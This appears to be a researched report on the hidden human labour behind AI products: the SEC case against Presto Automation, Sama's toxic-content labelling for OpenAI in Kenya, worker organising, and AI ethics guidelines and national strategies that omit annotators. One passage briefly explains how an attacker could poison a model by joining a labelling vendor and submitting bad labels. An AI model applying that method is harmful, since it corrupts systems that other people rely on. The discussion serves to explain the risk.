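Presto Automation sold American restaurants a system called Presto Voice, which was supposed to take drive-through orders. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, describes how the system really worked.

A driver spoke into the restaurant's microphone, and Presto's software converted the speech to text. The text appeared on the screen of an agent in a country such as the Philippines or India, who entered the order. The software then turned the confirmation back into speech. A machine would have seemed to the driver to have understood the order. In the first version built on Presto's own technology, introduced in September 2022, an agent had to enter every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed an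 agent for about 70% of orders.

During this period, Presto filed five documents with the SEC stating that its product eliminated "human order taking". It also told investors that more than 95% of orders went through without intervention, but it counted only intervention by restaurant staff. If staff stepped in on four of 100 orders, Presto could report a "non-intervention" rate of 96%, even if agents abroad had typed in all 100. Several executives objected internally. One complained in January 2023 that Presto was giving investors its accuracy figures without telling them that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

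The SEC also found that Presto had been deceptive about whose software it used. Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on another company's technology, Hi Auto's, but Presto's filings called it "our technology".

Presto corrected its account in stages after it learned that the SEC was investigating. In October 2023 it disclosed that agents outside the restaurants entered and checked orders. In November it said that more than 70% of orders needed these agents, and in December it explained that this figure applied only to the few restaurants testing the newer version. Most of the others needed agents for every order. Gizmodo noticed that Presto had also changed "human intervention" to "restaurant staff intervention" in its advertising. A financial analyst who covered Presto's stock did not learn how many orders people handled until the November filing, so few customers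 can have known before then.

Presto settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered the company to stop breaking the rules but did not fine it, after considering its cooperation and poor finances.

### What investors can demand

Both cases depend on the idea of a *material* fact, one that a reasonable investor would consider important when deciding whether to invest. Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, one of the provisions Presto broke, forbids a company to obtain money by misstating a material fact or by omitting one whose absence makes its other statements misleading. The SEC does not have to prove intent to deceive, because negligence is enough.

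Whether people do the work is easily material to investors. A company whose software takes the orders can serve a thousand more restaurants at little extra cost, while a company that relies on people has to hire more of them. Those workers' pay enters this calculation only as an expense. If Presto had accurately told investors that it paid its agents two dollars an hour, it would have complied with the law, and some investors might have welcomed the low labor cost.

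The SEC found that Presto "hired, trained, and supervised" the people who took customers' orders. Training and supervision are typical signs of employment, and a contractor could cite them to argue that a company had misclassified her. The SEC used the finding to establish how heavily the product relied on people. The SEC's legal order doesn't mention the workers' wages, hours or legal status, and gives them no remedy. The investigation did put their existence on the public record, which Presto had not done voluntarily.

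By the same test, investors will generally hear more about annotation from the companies that sell it than from the companies that buy it. Appen's shareholders would want to know that it had lost its Google contract, but for Google the contract was a small expense. A developer would have a stronger reason to report on its annotation suppliers if a strike or lawsuit threatened its own profits, but investors would then read about the workers as a business risk.

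IBM and Writer were the only companies in the 2025 index to publish what their models cost to build, and neither listed payments to annotation workers separately. IBM estimated $10 million for one of its models, including $4 million for processing data. Writer gave a total of $7 million to $8 million, most of it for computing power.

### Newlands's argument about strategic visibility

Presto concealed its human agents when it wanted to look like a software company, and later described them as a way to keep orders accurate. The sociologist Newlands (2021) offers a general explanation for such behaviour in *Lifting the curtain*, an article about companies that sell ready-made AI services to other firms. The client usually had no part in building the service and cannot tell how much human effort went into it. Information about how, where and for whom the vendor produces its services is therefore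 a valuable secret, and the vendor reveals as much as suits its commercial interests.

A 2022 article from BI Norwegian Business School, where Newlands was a research fellow, describes what vendors gain by keeping workers "backstage". The vendors can keep promoting AI as imitating or surpassing human intelligence and reducing labour costs, which helps them raise money. They also avoid awkward questions about privacy and ethics. Newlands worries that workers receive lower salaries and less recognition as a result.

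Nate fits the argument closely, if the allegations are true. The company's appeal to investors rested on automation, and Saniger allegedly hid the workers even from most of his own staff. Presto is more complicated. Its executives discussed the human workers frankly among themselves, and one wrote in January 2022 that accuracy was not a major worry because humans were involved, though their involvement was an embarrassment in front of investors. Presto's later openness fits the argument less well, because it began only after the SEC became involved. Newlands explains what vendors reveal by choice, and a regulator had largely taken that choice away.

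The transparency index provides a broader test than enforcement cases, which involve companies that prosecutors and regulators believe have lied. Its results partly support her. In 2024, several developers volunteered that they used no human labour, which is easy to admit, but only one of those that did use it disclosed wages. Outsiders cannot tell whether the rest hid their workers' pay for strategic reasons or never learned what it was.

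### Are there good reasons for secrecy?

When companies do explain why they withhold information, they mostly cite competition. In the 2025 index, Anthropic gave the same explanation for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google withheld information on 30 indicators and sometimes gave more specific reasons, such as the risk that rivals could work out how it builds its models.

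Commercial secrecy is a convincing reason to withhold some facts about annotation. If a developer suddenly hired 500 accountants to write tax questions, its rivals could guess what it planned to sell next. The instructions it gives its raters are even more revealing, because they describe how the finished chatbot should behave. Average pay by country, across all projects over the past year, would reveal very little about the developer's plans or the chatbot's behaviour. Rivals might use the figure to lure workers away with better offers, but that would benefit the workers. A description of the counselling available to people who read violent material would reveal nothing about the model.

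The trade-secret argument is also easy to misuse. Saniger allegedly cited trade secrecy to stop his own employees from learning that the automation did not work.

Companies also often cite contracts as a reason not to disclose information. IBM told the index's researchers that its agreement with Webhose, one of its data suppliers, prohibited it from discussing what it paid, and the researchers accepted this as an answer. A company has to honor such an agreement once it has signed it, but large developers have considerable power over the terms on which they buy annotation and can often decide what their vendors must keep confidential. A developer that cites a confidentiality clause may have asked for it. It could instead agree with the vendor that both may publish pay and working conditions.

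Workers can also be harmed by not knowing who the client is. In *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, Dias (2026) describes people who sell selfies, recordings of the inside of their homes and even photographs of their identity documents, often without finding out who the buyer is. Investigating takes a long time because there are so many companies to search through. Using the business database Crunchbase, SOMO counted almost 500 in AI data collection and labelling.

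Google has a stronger argument about security, which is that details about training data could help someone "poison" a model by slipping harmful examples into the data. An attacker who knew which vendor handled an annotation project could sign up as a worker and submit bad labels on purpose. Vendors' routine checks would catch some of these labels, but a group of attackers might get past them. This is a reasonable case for keeping the names of current projects secret, and perhaps the vendor's name as well, but not for keeping wages secret. Companies can also find a safe level of detail when they want to. Eight of the 13, including Anthropic and Google, told the index's researchers how they guard their models against theft.

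The remaining explanation is that the developer does not know. That may often be true, but developers choose what to ask their vendors. Amazon, for example, could add a question about pay to its cybersecurity checks on annotation vendors.

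## OpenAI and Sama in Kenya: what press exposure changed

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no rule required it to say who had labelled its data. Two months later, the TIME magazine article *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that about three dozen people in Nairobi had read descriptions of rape, murder and child abuse so that a program could learn to recognise such text. They worked for Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm that called itself an "ethical AI" company and also labelled data for Google, Meta and Microsoft.

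### Why a filter needed human readers

GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, wrote fluently but was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks, because OpenAI had trained it on hundreds of billions of words from the internet. Perrigo estimates that even hundreds of people would have needed decades to read that text, so OpenAI could not clean it up by hand.

OpenAI borrowed a method from social media companies. People label sample passages, for instance as hate speech or descriptions of sexual abuse, so that a program can learn to recognise similar ones. OpenAI built such a detector into ChatGPT to catch toxic answers before users saw them. It also used the work to help remove toxic text from its training data.

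The detector spares people from reading billions of words, but building it required a few people to read a selection of the worst ones. That selection also has to include hard cases. One Sama worker asked OpenAI whether a story in which the characters' consent was ambiguous counted as sexual violence, and the document that records her question doesn't include an answer.

### What OpenAI paid and what the workers took home

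In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, and began sending it tens of thousands of passages of text. Sama assigned separate teams of workers to passages about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. Most of the labellers were "agents", the most junior grade, with a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month, or about $170. They also received a monthly bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit, and could earn a little more for speed and accuracy. An agent who beat every target took home $1.44 an hour. Sama disputed several of the workers' claims:

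| | Workers and documents, as reported by Perrigo | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers could get only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time |

The number of passages matters because some ran to more than 1,000 words, which take an average reader about four minutes to read. A worker with 250 passages to label had just over two minutes for each, while a worker with 70 had almost eight.

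Perrigo notes that OpenAI's rate was six to nine times what the workers took home. As Sama pointed out, this compares after-tax wages with a price that also had to cover offices, managers and benefits, so the ratio overstates Sama's profit. Even so, higher pay would have cost OpenAI little. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours, so paying workers $2 more an hour would have added about $32,000 before tax. By January 2023, OpenAI was reportedly in talks with investors at a valuation of $29 billion.

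OpenAI confirmed that Sama's workers had contributed to the detector. It said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty, see a counsellor alone and limit their exposure to explicit content. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had mentally scarred them.

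### Two explanations for how it ended

In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images. It delivered 1,400 images and billed $787.50. According to the billing document, some belonged to OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse, images of which are illegal to possess in the United States. Sama said that OpenAI had added the illegal categories after work began, and that Sama cancelled all its OpenAI projects once staff in East Africa raised concerns. OpenAI called the incident a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened the files.

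Managers gave four employees a different explanation, that Sama was ending the work because of an earlier TIME investigation by Perrigo. That investigation, published on 14 February, was about Sama workers who moderated Facebook posts for as little as $1.50 an hour. Three days later, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would be "winding down the OpenAI work". The timing fits both explanations, which may both be true.

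Sama delivered its last batch of labels in March 2022, eight months ahead of schedule. The article about OpenAI came out ten months later, too late to improve conditions for the workers. The earlier article may have helped to end the work, but not all of the workers welcomed that. Most moved to projects without the explicit-content bonus, which had made up almost 30% of an agent's regular pay, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when managers said they wanted to protect staff from such material, the staff replied that "it was a way to provide for our families".

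### Secrecy, and the value of a payslip

OpenAI does not name its outsourcing firms, and other clients could hide their ties to such firms later. When the Facebook story appeared, a Lufthansa subsidiary had Sama remove the evidence of their relationship from Sama's website.

The workers knew what they were doing and for whom, but confidentiality agreements often stop data workers from telling outsiders. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) surveyed mostly former content moderators, most of whom had worked for Sama. Of the 63 who answered a question about problems at work, 42 named strict confidentiality agreements and 52 named fear of reprisal for speaking up. An employer rarely has to sue to enforce such an agreement. If a worker's contract lasts only a few months, the employer can decline to renew it.

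Job titles can also hide the work. Some outsourcing firms describe their business as "call centre services" and employ annotators and moderators as "customer service representatives", according to the union that took part in the study.

Perrigo got past all this with anonymous interviews with workers and hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, which made the story hard to deny. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), an investigation by a labour rights group, drew on interviews with 113 data workers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. This time OpenAI replied that it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks company responses to such allegations. The reply does not prove the workers wrong, because a worker who has promised not to keep or share documents often has only her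 word to offer, while the company she accuses has the records.

### A petition and two appeals to Washington

In July 2023 four former workers on the OpenAI project petitioned Kenya's parliament on behalf of their team. Musau (2023), in *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*, lists their complaints. They said that Sama's temporary contracts had not properly described the job, that they had received no psychological support, and that they had developed severe mental illnesses, including post-traumatic stress disorder. They wanted parliament to:

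- investigate Sama, other firms doing similar work and the Ministry of Labour's own record;
- withdraw the licences of companies that contributed to exploitation;
- regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work and extend the Employment Act's protection to outsourced workers;
- add exposure to harmful content to the occupational hazards that health and safety law recognises.

The final demand was the most practical because employers already have duties concerning recognised hazards. If the law had recognised reading harmful text as a hazard, workers would not have had to persuade a court that it can injure people.

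In ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*, OpenAI called the annotation "challenging work" and said it set "ethical and wellness standards" for its annotators, but did not address the specific claims. A company can change such standards whenever it likes, and workers cannot sue over them. Sama replied in The Standard's *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions* that it had never completed its "pilot project" with OpenAI and no longer moderated content. The word "pilot" understates the work, which covered three contracts and produced labels for a tool inside ChatGPT.

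The petition created no enforceable rights. It could lead to them only if parliament changed the law, and AFP reported that Kenya still had no law on annotation work in 2025.

On 13 September 2023 Representative Pramila Jayapal and Senator Edward Markey led a group of US legislators in writing to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Inflection AI, Scale AI and IBM. According to the Office of Representative Pramila Jayapal (2023), the letter called on the companies to answer for the working conditions of their data workers. Computer Weekly's *US lawmakers write to AI firms about ‘gruelling’ work conditions* reports that the signatories, who included Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders, described low wages without benefits, constant surveillance, wage theft and mass rejections of finished work. The companies could ignore the letter without breaking any rule, because it was neither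 a subpoena nor a law.

In May 2024, when Kenya's president, William Ruto, visited Washington, Kenyan data workers wrote an open letter asking President Biden to make labour protections part of the US-Kenya trade relationship. Unlike the letter, a trade agreement could have contained binding commitments, though governments usually enforce these against one another.

### Courts and a bill

Kenya's courts have gone further than its parliament, but in cases about content moderators. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Perrigo's Facebook investigation led to a lawsuit against Facebook in Kenya and a vote by workers to form a union. Meta, which owns Facebook, argued that a Kenyan court could not hear the case because Meta was not based in Kenya and did not trade there. The court rejected this argument in February 2023, and Meta lost an appeal on the point in 2024.

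Moderators who had lost their jobs brought a second case, which raised the question of who employed them. They had worked through an outsourcing firm, but in an interim ruling on 2 June 2023, the judge treated Meta as their employer (*Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others*, Kenya Law, 2023). Another court later reviewed the ruling. If a final judgment also treated Meta as the employer, moderators could enforce an employer's duties against the outsourcing firm's client, and annotation workers would have a precedent to cite.

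*30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) describes a new claim in 2026 for about $28 million against Meta and Sama. In mid-November, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) still treated responsibility for the harm to moderators as an open question.

Kenya's government has tried to protect the outsourcing industry. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that 35 tech workers went to court to stop a bill that they said put foreign investment ahead of their rights. They argued that the Senate had not consulted the public. They also said that President Ruto had announced in December 2024 that he would change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. According to the workers, technology companies had threatened to take their investments elsewhere unless the bill passed.

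Joan Kinyua, who leads a Kenyan association of data labellers, told the AI Now Institute, an American research group, that the measure had passed and that workers could now sue only the outsourcing firm. If she is right, the law removes the duty that the Meta cases were trying to establish. The 2026 claim against Meta suggests that workers and their lawyers think suing the company may still be possible, although the new law might not apply to earlier events.

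Another ruling in 2026 was more helpful. Omelo and Nyarianya, in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*, report that a Kenyan court granted outsourced workers the right to join trade unions and to benefit from collective agreements at their workplace. Workers can enforce this right, but it helps little in an office where no union has negotiated an agreement. Pidoux and colleagues write that problems with the government have prevented the moderators' own union from registering, which also cuts it off from independent funding.

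### Workers as researchers and organisers

The Data Workers' Inquiry lets data workers decide what to ask and what to print, which journalists and academics usually decide for them. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, by its organisers Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, explains the method. They took the idea from Karl Marx, who in 1880 published a list of 100 questions for French workers about their conditions.

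Between 2023 and 2025 the project hired 25 data workers from ten countries as researchers. Each worked 50 to 70 hours over two or three months at €35 an hour, the wage of a junior academic in Germany. The total would have been more than half a year's pay for a Sama agent on the OpenAI project. The workers received training in research methods, chose their own questions and interviewed colleagues. They produced 21 works, including comics, podcasts and an animated film. Mathenge, one of the four petitioners, made a documentary about the founding of the African Content Moderators Union.

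Local lawyers checked each work before publication because many of the researchers had signed confidentiality agreements. Three people who moderated Meta's platforms in Germany for the outsourcing firm Telus Digital named both companies in their podcast. They used pseudonyms, had their voices distorted and spoke German so that their accents in English would not identify them. A Venezuelan worker published under her own name but did not name the platforms. Both groups' demands later reached the European Parliament.

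While collecting the stories of migrant women at Sama for the project, Botlhokwa Ranta learned that dismissed workers were stranded in Nairobi with expiring visas. She and the organisers set up a fund that bought passports and tickets home for 11 women.

The organisers recruited people already involved in organising, partly because these people would know how to handle the risks. The results are therefore good evidence of what can happen in this work, but not of how often it happens. Miceli and colleagues acknowledge that the confidentiality agreements limited how far the workers could turn their findings into political action.

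Kinyua and other labellers founded the Data Labelers Association because they had nowhere to report unpaid wages or harmful tasks. She says that Kenyan discussions of "platform workers" covered drivers and delivery riders but not labellers. A visit by a German works council, which employees elect to represent them, encouraged the labellers to start the association. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that it campaigns for better pay, benefits and mental health care, and for an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day labelling pornography frame by frame, then worked a second job posing as a chatbot that exchanged sexual messages with customers. He told Koebler that the work had left him unable to be intimate with his wife.

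In late November 2026, more than a hundred people attended the online launch of Data Workers United, a network meant to connect such groups across borders. The Distributed AI Research Institute and the Berlin group Superrr set it up with data workers from several countries. According to Dachwitz (2026), in *Data Workers United*, its funding comes from the philanthropic network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. The organisers plan training, support for labour disputes and a global congress in autumn 2027. One participant asked how to organise where no community existed and people could not legally discuss their work. A colleague from Venezuela advised her to start by talking to others and collecting information.

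### A map of the industry in Africa

The moderators' union had tried something similar on a larger scale when its leaders worked with Swiss-based researchers on the study by Pidoux and colleagues between August 2024 and March 2025. Two of the petitioners, Mathenge and Okinyi, co-authored it. The team first searched the websites of companies where data workers had been employed, using what the workers knew about name changes and hidden lines of business. It identified 17 firms, ten of which had active operations in Africa, together covering 43 of the continent's 55 countries.

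The map is useful mainly for showing where the firms are, because its employee counts are not credible. It lists Africashore with more than three million employees, more than Walmart has, and the 410,000 listed for Teleperformance Nigeria looks like a worldwide total. The study also concludes that African workers mostly serve North American and European clients. That is plausible, but the team had client information for only seven firms, and the named clients include South African businesses such as Standard Bank and Vodacom.

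For the second part, the union sent an online questionnaire through its own network, and 81 people answered at least some of it. More than half (38 of 62) worked more than eight hours a day, but only 27 of 61 had contracts for that many. Fifteen people had contracts of less than three months, and 14 of them had worked at Sama. Of the 58 who answered the question about pay, 47 (81%) earned $500 a month or less, compared with average monthly earnings of $590 in Kenya. The study gives this share as 72% because it leaves out the five people who earned less than $100.

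Pidoux and colleagues say that their sample is not representative. Almost all the respondents lived in Kenya, 83% were unemployed at the time, and a union's network is likely to reach people with grievances. Only 21 of the 81 had ever labelled data, and three had done only that. The answers are better evidence for the moderators' complaints about Sama than for any claim about annotation workers across Africa.

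### Better than the alternatives?

Sama and its workers largely agree about how much it paid, but disagree about what to compare the pay with. The technology site Condia quotes the company as saying that it paid 26,600 to 40,000 shillings a month, more than double Kenya's minimum wage and well above a living wage. The workers' figures come to roughly 29,600 shillings with the explicit-content bonus. Kenya has no single minimum wage. Sama's defenders can argue that its critics compare Nairobi wages with San Francisco ones, but Perrigo used the minimum wage for a Nairobi receptionist, $1.52 an hour, which was slightly more than an agent took home after tax.

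The comparison with local jobs is still a serious argument. Kinyua herself describes a country full of graduates with no jobs, and the workers who told Sama's managers that they had families to feed were not asking to be taken off the work. According to Pidoux and colleagues, the union objects to the conditions of data work, not to the work itself.

Higher pay can compensate people for a risk only if they know about it when they accept the job, and the petitioners say their contracts did not mention it. The bonus was also only $70 a month and ended with the project, while workers say their symptoms continued, so it is hard to defend as fair compensation for lasting psychological harm.

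### When the client can leave

Kinyua thinks "naming and shaming" works where laws do not, because companies fear bad publicity for their products. The Kenyan case partly supports her. Press exposure made OpenAI confirm work it had not publicised, drew American legislators' attention to the subject, and helped moderators to organise and sue. None of the evidence shows that it raised wages on the OpenAI project or got the project's workers treatment for their injuries.

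Press exposure did make the work less attractive to Sama. In January 2023 the company announced it would give up all its remaining work with sensitive content, including a $3.9 million contract with Facebook. Perrigo reported that about 200 jobs were lost, while Privacy International's *Kenyan content moderators sue over working conditions* reports that 260 moderators were laid off. Facebook still needed moderators, and the work went to another outsourcing firm, Majorel. Two of the union's leaders lost their jobs in the transfer, which they regard as retaliation. Several of the union's spokespeople have since been blacklisted in the industry.

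A client can therefore respond to bad publicity by changing vendors, and the workers who spoke out may suffer for it. This is more a reason not to rely on exposure alone than a reason to avoid it. If OpenAI had owed the workers a duty of its own, such as the due diligence that some governments require of large companies, ending the contract would not necessarily have ended its responsibility.

Sama's dependence on a few large clients became clear again in April 2026. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that the company failed to persuade Meta to stay and issued redundancy notices under section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act. That section entitles employees to at least a month's notice and severance pay, more than Amazon's contractors could claim when Mechanical Turk closed. Sama's employees can enforce these rights against Sama, but to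 claim anything from Meta they would first have to persuade a court that Meta had also been their employer.

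## AI ethics guidelines and national strategies: counting the omission

OpenAI responded to the 2023 Kenyan petition by pointing to ethical standards it had set for itself. Such standards were common by then. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) analysed 200 AI guidelines and policy documents from 37 countries, 129 of them published between 2017 and 2019. Companies, governments, universities and campaign groups wrote them to set out principles for AI, such as fairness and transparency. Governments have also published national AI strategies, which describe how a country hopes to develop and profit from AI.

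Companies can ignore almost all of these documents without penalty. *Politics by Automatic Means?*, a critique of AI ethics at work, reports that a public inventory of 173 sets of principles contained only eight binding agreements. The documents still show which problems their authors considered part of AI governance.

### Hagendorff's count

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compares 21 of the major AI ethics guidelines. Hagendorff searched academic databases and Google for documents from the previous five years that tried to cover AI ethics as a whole. He left out most national documents but kept one each from the European Commission's expert group, the Obama administration and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to represent the three largest AI powers. He also left out company policies, except for a few that press coverage had made well known, such as those of Google,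 Microsoft and IBM.

He then made a table of 22 issues and marked which documents covered each one. He counted an issue as covered only if the document discussed it in at least a paragraph, unless the whole document was so short that it consisted of passing mentions.

One row of the table is for "hidden costs", which Hagendorff defines as labelling, clickwork, content moderation, energy and resources. In the 2019 preprint, 17 of the 21 documents covered privacy and one covered hidden costs. For the journal version, Hagendorff (2020) added one more document, and the totals changed slightly:

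| Issue | Preprint, out of 21 | Journal version, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 17 | 18 |
| Fairness, non-discrimination, justice | 17 | 18 |
| Safety, cybersecurity | 15 | 16 |
| Common good, sustainability, well-being | 15 | 16 |
| Future of employment (the journal version adds "worker rights") | 8 | 9 |
| Hidden costs | 1 | 2 |

The only mark in the preprint went to a 2018 report by the AI Now Institute. The document he added, AI Now's 2019 report, almost certainly accounts for the second mark, since he singles it out as an exception in his text. So one research group wrote both documents that covered hidden costs, and no company or government wrote either.

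The row combines labour with energy, so a report that discussed only the electricity used by data centres could have been marked. At most two documents, therefore, discussed labelling at any length. A guideline that mentioned labellers in a single sentence could have been left unmarked. Some documents were also too short to cover much, such as Microsoft's 75-word list. But the longest, from the engineers' association IEEE, had 108,092 words and covered 18 of the 22 issues, not including hidden costs. The principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were not marked for hidden costs either.

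Hagendorff concedes that his sample favours Western documents, because he read only those in English. Corrêa and colleagues read 200 documents in five languages and still found labour rights among the least-mentioned of their 17 principles, though only one of the documents came from Africa. They define the principle narrowly, saying that workers should keep their rights when AI mediates or augments their work. This would apply to a warehouse worker whose shifts a program assigns. It would also apply to an annotation worker if software rates and pays her, but not because she produced the training data.

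### Problems that software can fix

Hagendorff argues that guidelines mention privacy often and labelling rarely because they favour problems for which engineers have a technical fix or could develop one. Suppose a bank's loan program wrongly rejects more women than men. Engineers can define fairness as equal error rates, measure the gap and adjust the program until the gap closes. Similarly, they can protect privacy by adding random noise to the data. In his view, guideline writers tend to treat an AI system as an isolated object for experts to improve, and neglect the people and resources needed to make it. Casilli (2024) agrees that developers tend to turn ethical principles into mathematics, but he relies partly on Hagendorff, so this is not independent confirmation.

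The argument fits the top and bottom of the table better than the middle. The common good appears in as many documents as safety does, although nobody has a formula for it. Low pay, by contrast, is easy to measure, and an hourly wage is simpler than any of the competing mathematical definitions of fairness.

Cost may be the more important difference. A developer can often reduce bias by changing its own program, and it can promise to serve the common good without changing anything. To raise a labeller's pay, it has to spend more and renegotiate with a vendor. Perhaps guideline writers prefer problems that developers can address without involving their suppliers, but Hagendorff's table has no cost data to test this.

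He also doubts that guidelines have much effect. He cites an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to make ethical decisions from their field. Those who had seen a professional code of ethics answered no differently from those who had not. The decisions were hypothetical, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about real projects, but it gives little reason to think that mentioning labellers in the guidelines would have raised their pay.

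### Fourteen African strategies

National strategies could matter more to annotation workers than ethics guidelines do, because a government can follow its strategy with laws and money. In *Africa's AI Policy Ambitions Ignore Energy, Climate and Labor Concerns* (August 2025), the media researcher Vincent Obia examines 14 strategies, some still in draft, from the African Union and 13 African countries. Obia reports that, on labor, most discuss only the jobs that automation may destroy. The strategies of Egypt, Lesotho, Mauritius, Nigeria and Zambia, for instance, propose retraining people who lose their jobs.

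Ghana and Rwanda encourage labelling as a source of work. Ghana's strategy lists it among the activities open to young people, as a way to "future-proof" the workforce. Rwanda hopes to build a local data industry, starting with annotation. According to Obia, neither government acknowledges how badly companies often treat African labellers.

He credits Kenya with the only strategy that directly mentions their exploitation, but this gives the strategy too much credit. The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) describes many Kenyans in AI as "stuck in bottom-of-pyramid and entry-level jobs such as data annotation", and concludes that they need better paths to promotion. The passage is about career progression and doesn't mention low pay, short contracts or the psychological harm that Sama's workers had reported two years earlier. Promotion to team leader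 would help an individual labeller, but someone else would then take her old job on the same terms.

The sentence also comes from a summary of interviews with government representatives and development partners, so it records their views and does not commit the government to anything. For other parts of its research, the government consulted industry, academia, civil society and local technology communities, and ran an online public survey. Annotation workers and trade unions do not appear in the strategy's account of this process.

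Elsewhere, the strategy lists Kenyans' fears about AI. The entry on labour is about automation in manufacturing, agriculture and services. Another entry mentions "data colonialism" and extractive practices by big technology companies, but is about control over personal information.

Obia also quotes a passage that names Sama as one of the international companies for which Kenyans label data. He thinks naming a company with Sama's reputation shows the government understands how serious the problem is. The passage could just as well be meant to advertise Kenya's experience with data labeling. Either way, he found no proposal in the strategy for dealing with exploitative work.

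### India: annotation as opportunity

Indian policymakers have written about annotation for longer, and in more detail. Ritvik Gupta and Nighat, of the Aapti Institute in Bengaluru, trace the subject through three policy documents in The Wire (2026):

- The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence of 2018 associates annotation with new kinds of work that could help the country respond to automation. It also proposes a national AI marketplace, part of which would be for annotation.
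- The National Education Policy of 2020 suggests that universities offer "targeted training" in annotation.
- The AI Governance Guidelines of 2025 propose a network of data labs to teach people across the country to annotate and curate data.

The two researchers find that India's AI policy does not respond to labour problems. The 2025 guidelines include a principle of putting people first, but it mainly covers people who use or oversee AI systems.

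India's government, unlike those that worry only about automation, treats annotation as part of the remedy for lost jobs. A clerk replaced by software could learn to label data. This is a good remedy only if the new job pays enough and lasts long enough, and the policies leave both pay and duration to the companies.

### Why the workers are missing

One explanation is that AI laws usually focus on the people a finished system affects. Posada (2024), in *On a More Comprehensive Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, criticises this focus in recent legislation from Canada, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. In one of his examples, Canada's Bill C-27, which never became law, the privacy provisions covered data that internet services collect from people and relied on tools such as informed consent and the right to have data erased. These tools are of little use to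 a Venezuelan whom a platform pays to draw boxes around cars, because they don't help her get better pay.

The bill's section on AI defined harm to include economic, physical and mental harm. Posada thought this might protect data workers, provided that Canada applied it to the development of AI as well as its use, and to people in other countries. India's "people first" principle has the same focus on users that he criticises. The texts are good evidence of this focus, but they don't show whether the drafters considered annotation workers and decided to leave them out, or never thought of them.

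Policy documents that discuss work usually focus on which jobs AI will replace. In Hagendorff's 2019 table, the one document that covered hidden costs was not among the eight that covered the future of employment. Obia found the same emphasis on automation in Africa. It is only a guess that worry about automation led policymakers to leave out annotation. A long strategy has room for both, and Kenya's mentions both. A more important reason may be that far more voters fear losing a job to AI than have ever labelled data for it.

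In countries that sell annotation, competition for outsourcing jobs probably explains more of the omission. Fairwork reports that President Ruto promised a million jobs through IT-enabled services and prioritised the growth of outsourcing companies such as Sama and Teleperformance. According to the Kenyan workers who went to court, he also promised to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. Kenya's strategy projects that 12 million young Africans will enter the labour force every year. A government under that pressure may fear that a minimum rate for annotation would send clients to a cheaper country. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* describes economic diversification, skills and domestic technological capacity as common priorities in African strategies, which all give governments a reason to welcome the industry.

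Obia concludes that African governments are willing to overlook labour problems as long as investment arrives. He infers this motive, since none of the passages he quotes states it. The inference is strong for Kenya, where the president's promises support it, and weaker for countries with little annotation work to protect. It also can't explain why Google's and Microsoft's principles omit annotation workers, because those companies buy annotation.

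Who wrote the guidelines could matter too. Companies wrote 24% of the documents that Corrêa and colleagues collected, and governments wrote another 24%. A company that buys annotation has an obvious reason to avoid promises about its price, but nobody has produced a draft from which a company removed such a promise. Hagendorff points to gender. Women made up only 31.3% of the named authors outside the AI Now reports, and he argues that the guidelines reflect a male-dominated style of ethics, which favours rules and calculation over care. He mainly contrasts them with the work of AI Now, which women lead. But AI Now also specialises in the social effects of AI, which would be reason enough for it to write about labellers.

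Obia worries that foreign donors can draw African policymakers away from African concerns. Germany's GIZ, the British foreign ministry, the European Union or the former US aid agency helped develop the strategies of Ghana, Kenya, Lesotho, Rwanda, Senegal and Zambia. But his findings give little support to the idea that donors kept annotation workers out of the strategies. Kenya had help from several donors, and its strategy is the only one that acknowledges the labellers' poor position. Egypt, Mauritius and Nigeria are not on his list of countries with donor involvement, and he cites all three as examples of strategies that discuss only automation. Kenya's government thanks GIZ in the strategy's acknowledgments, and less than a year later GIZ published a report that described data workers as "systematically undervalued".

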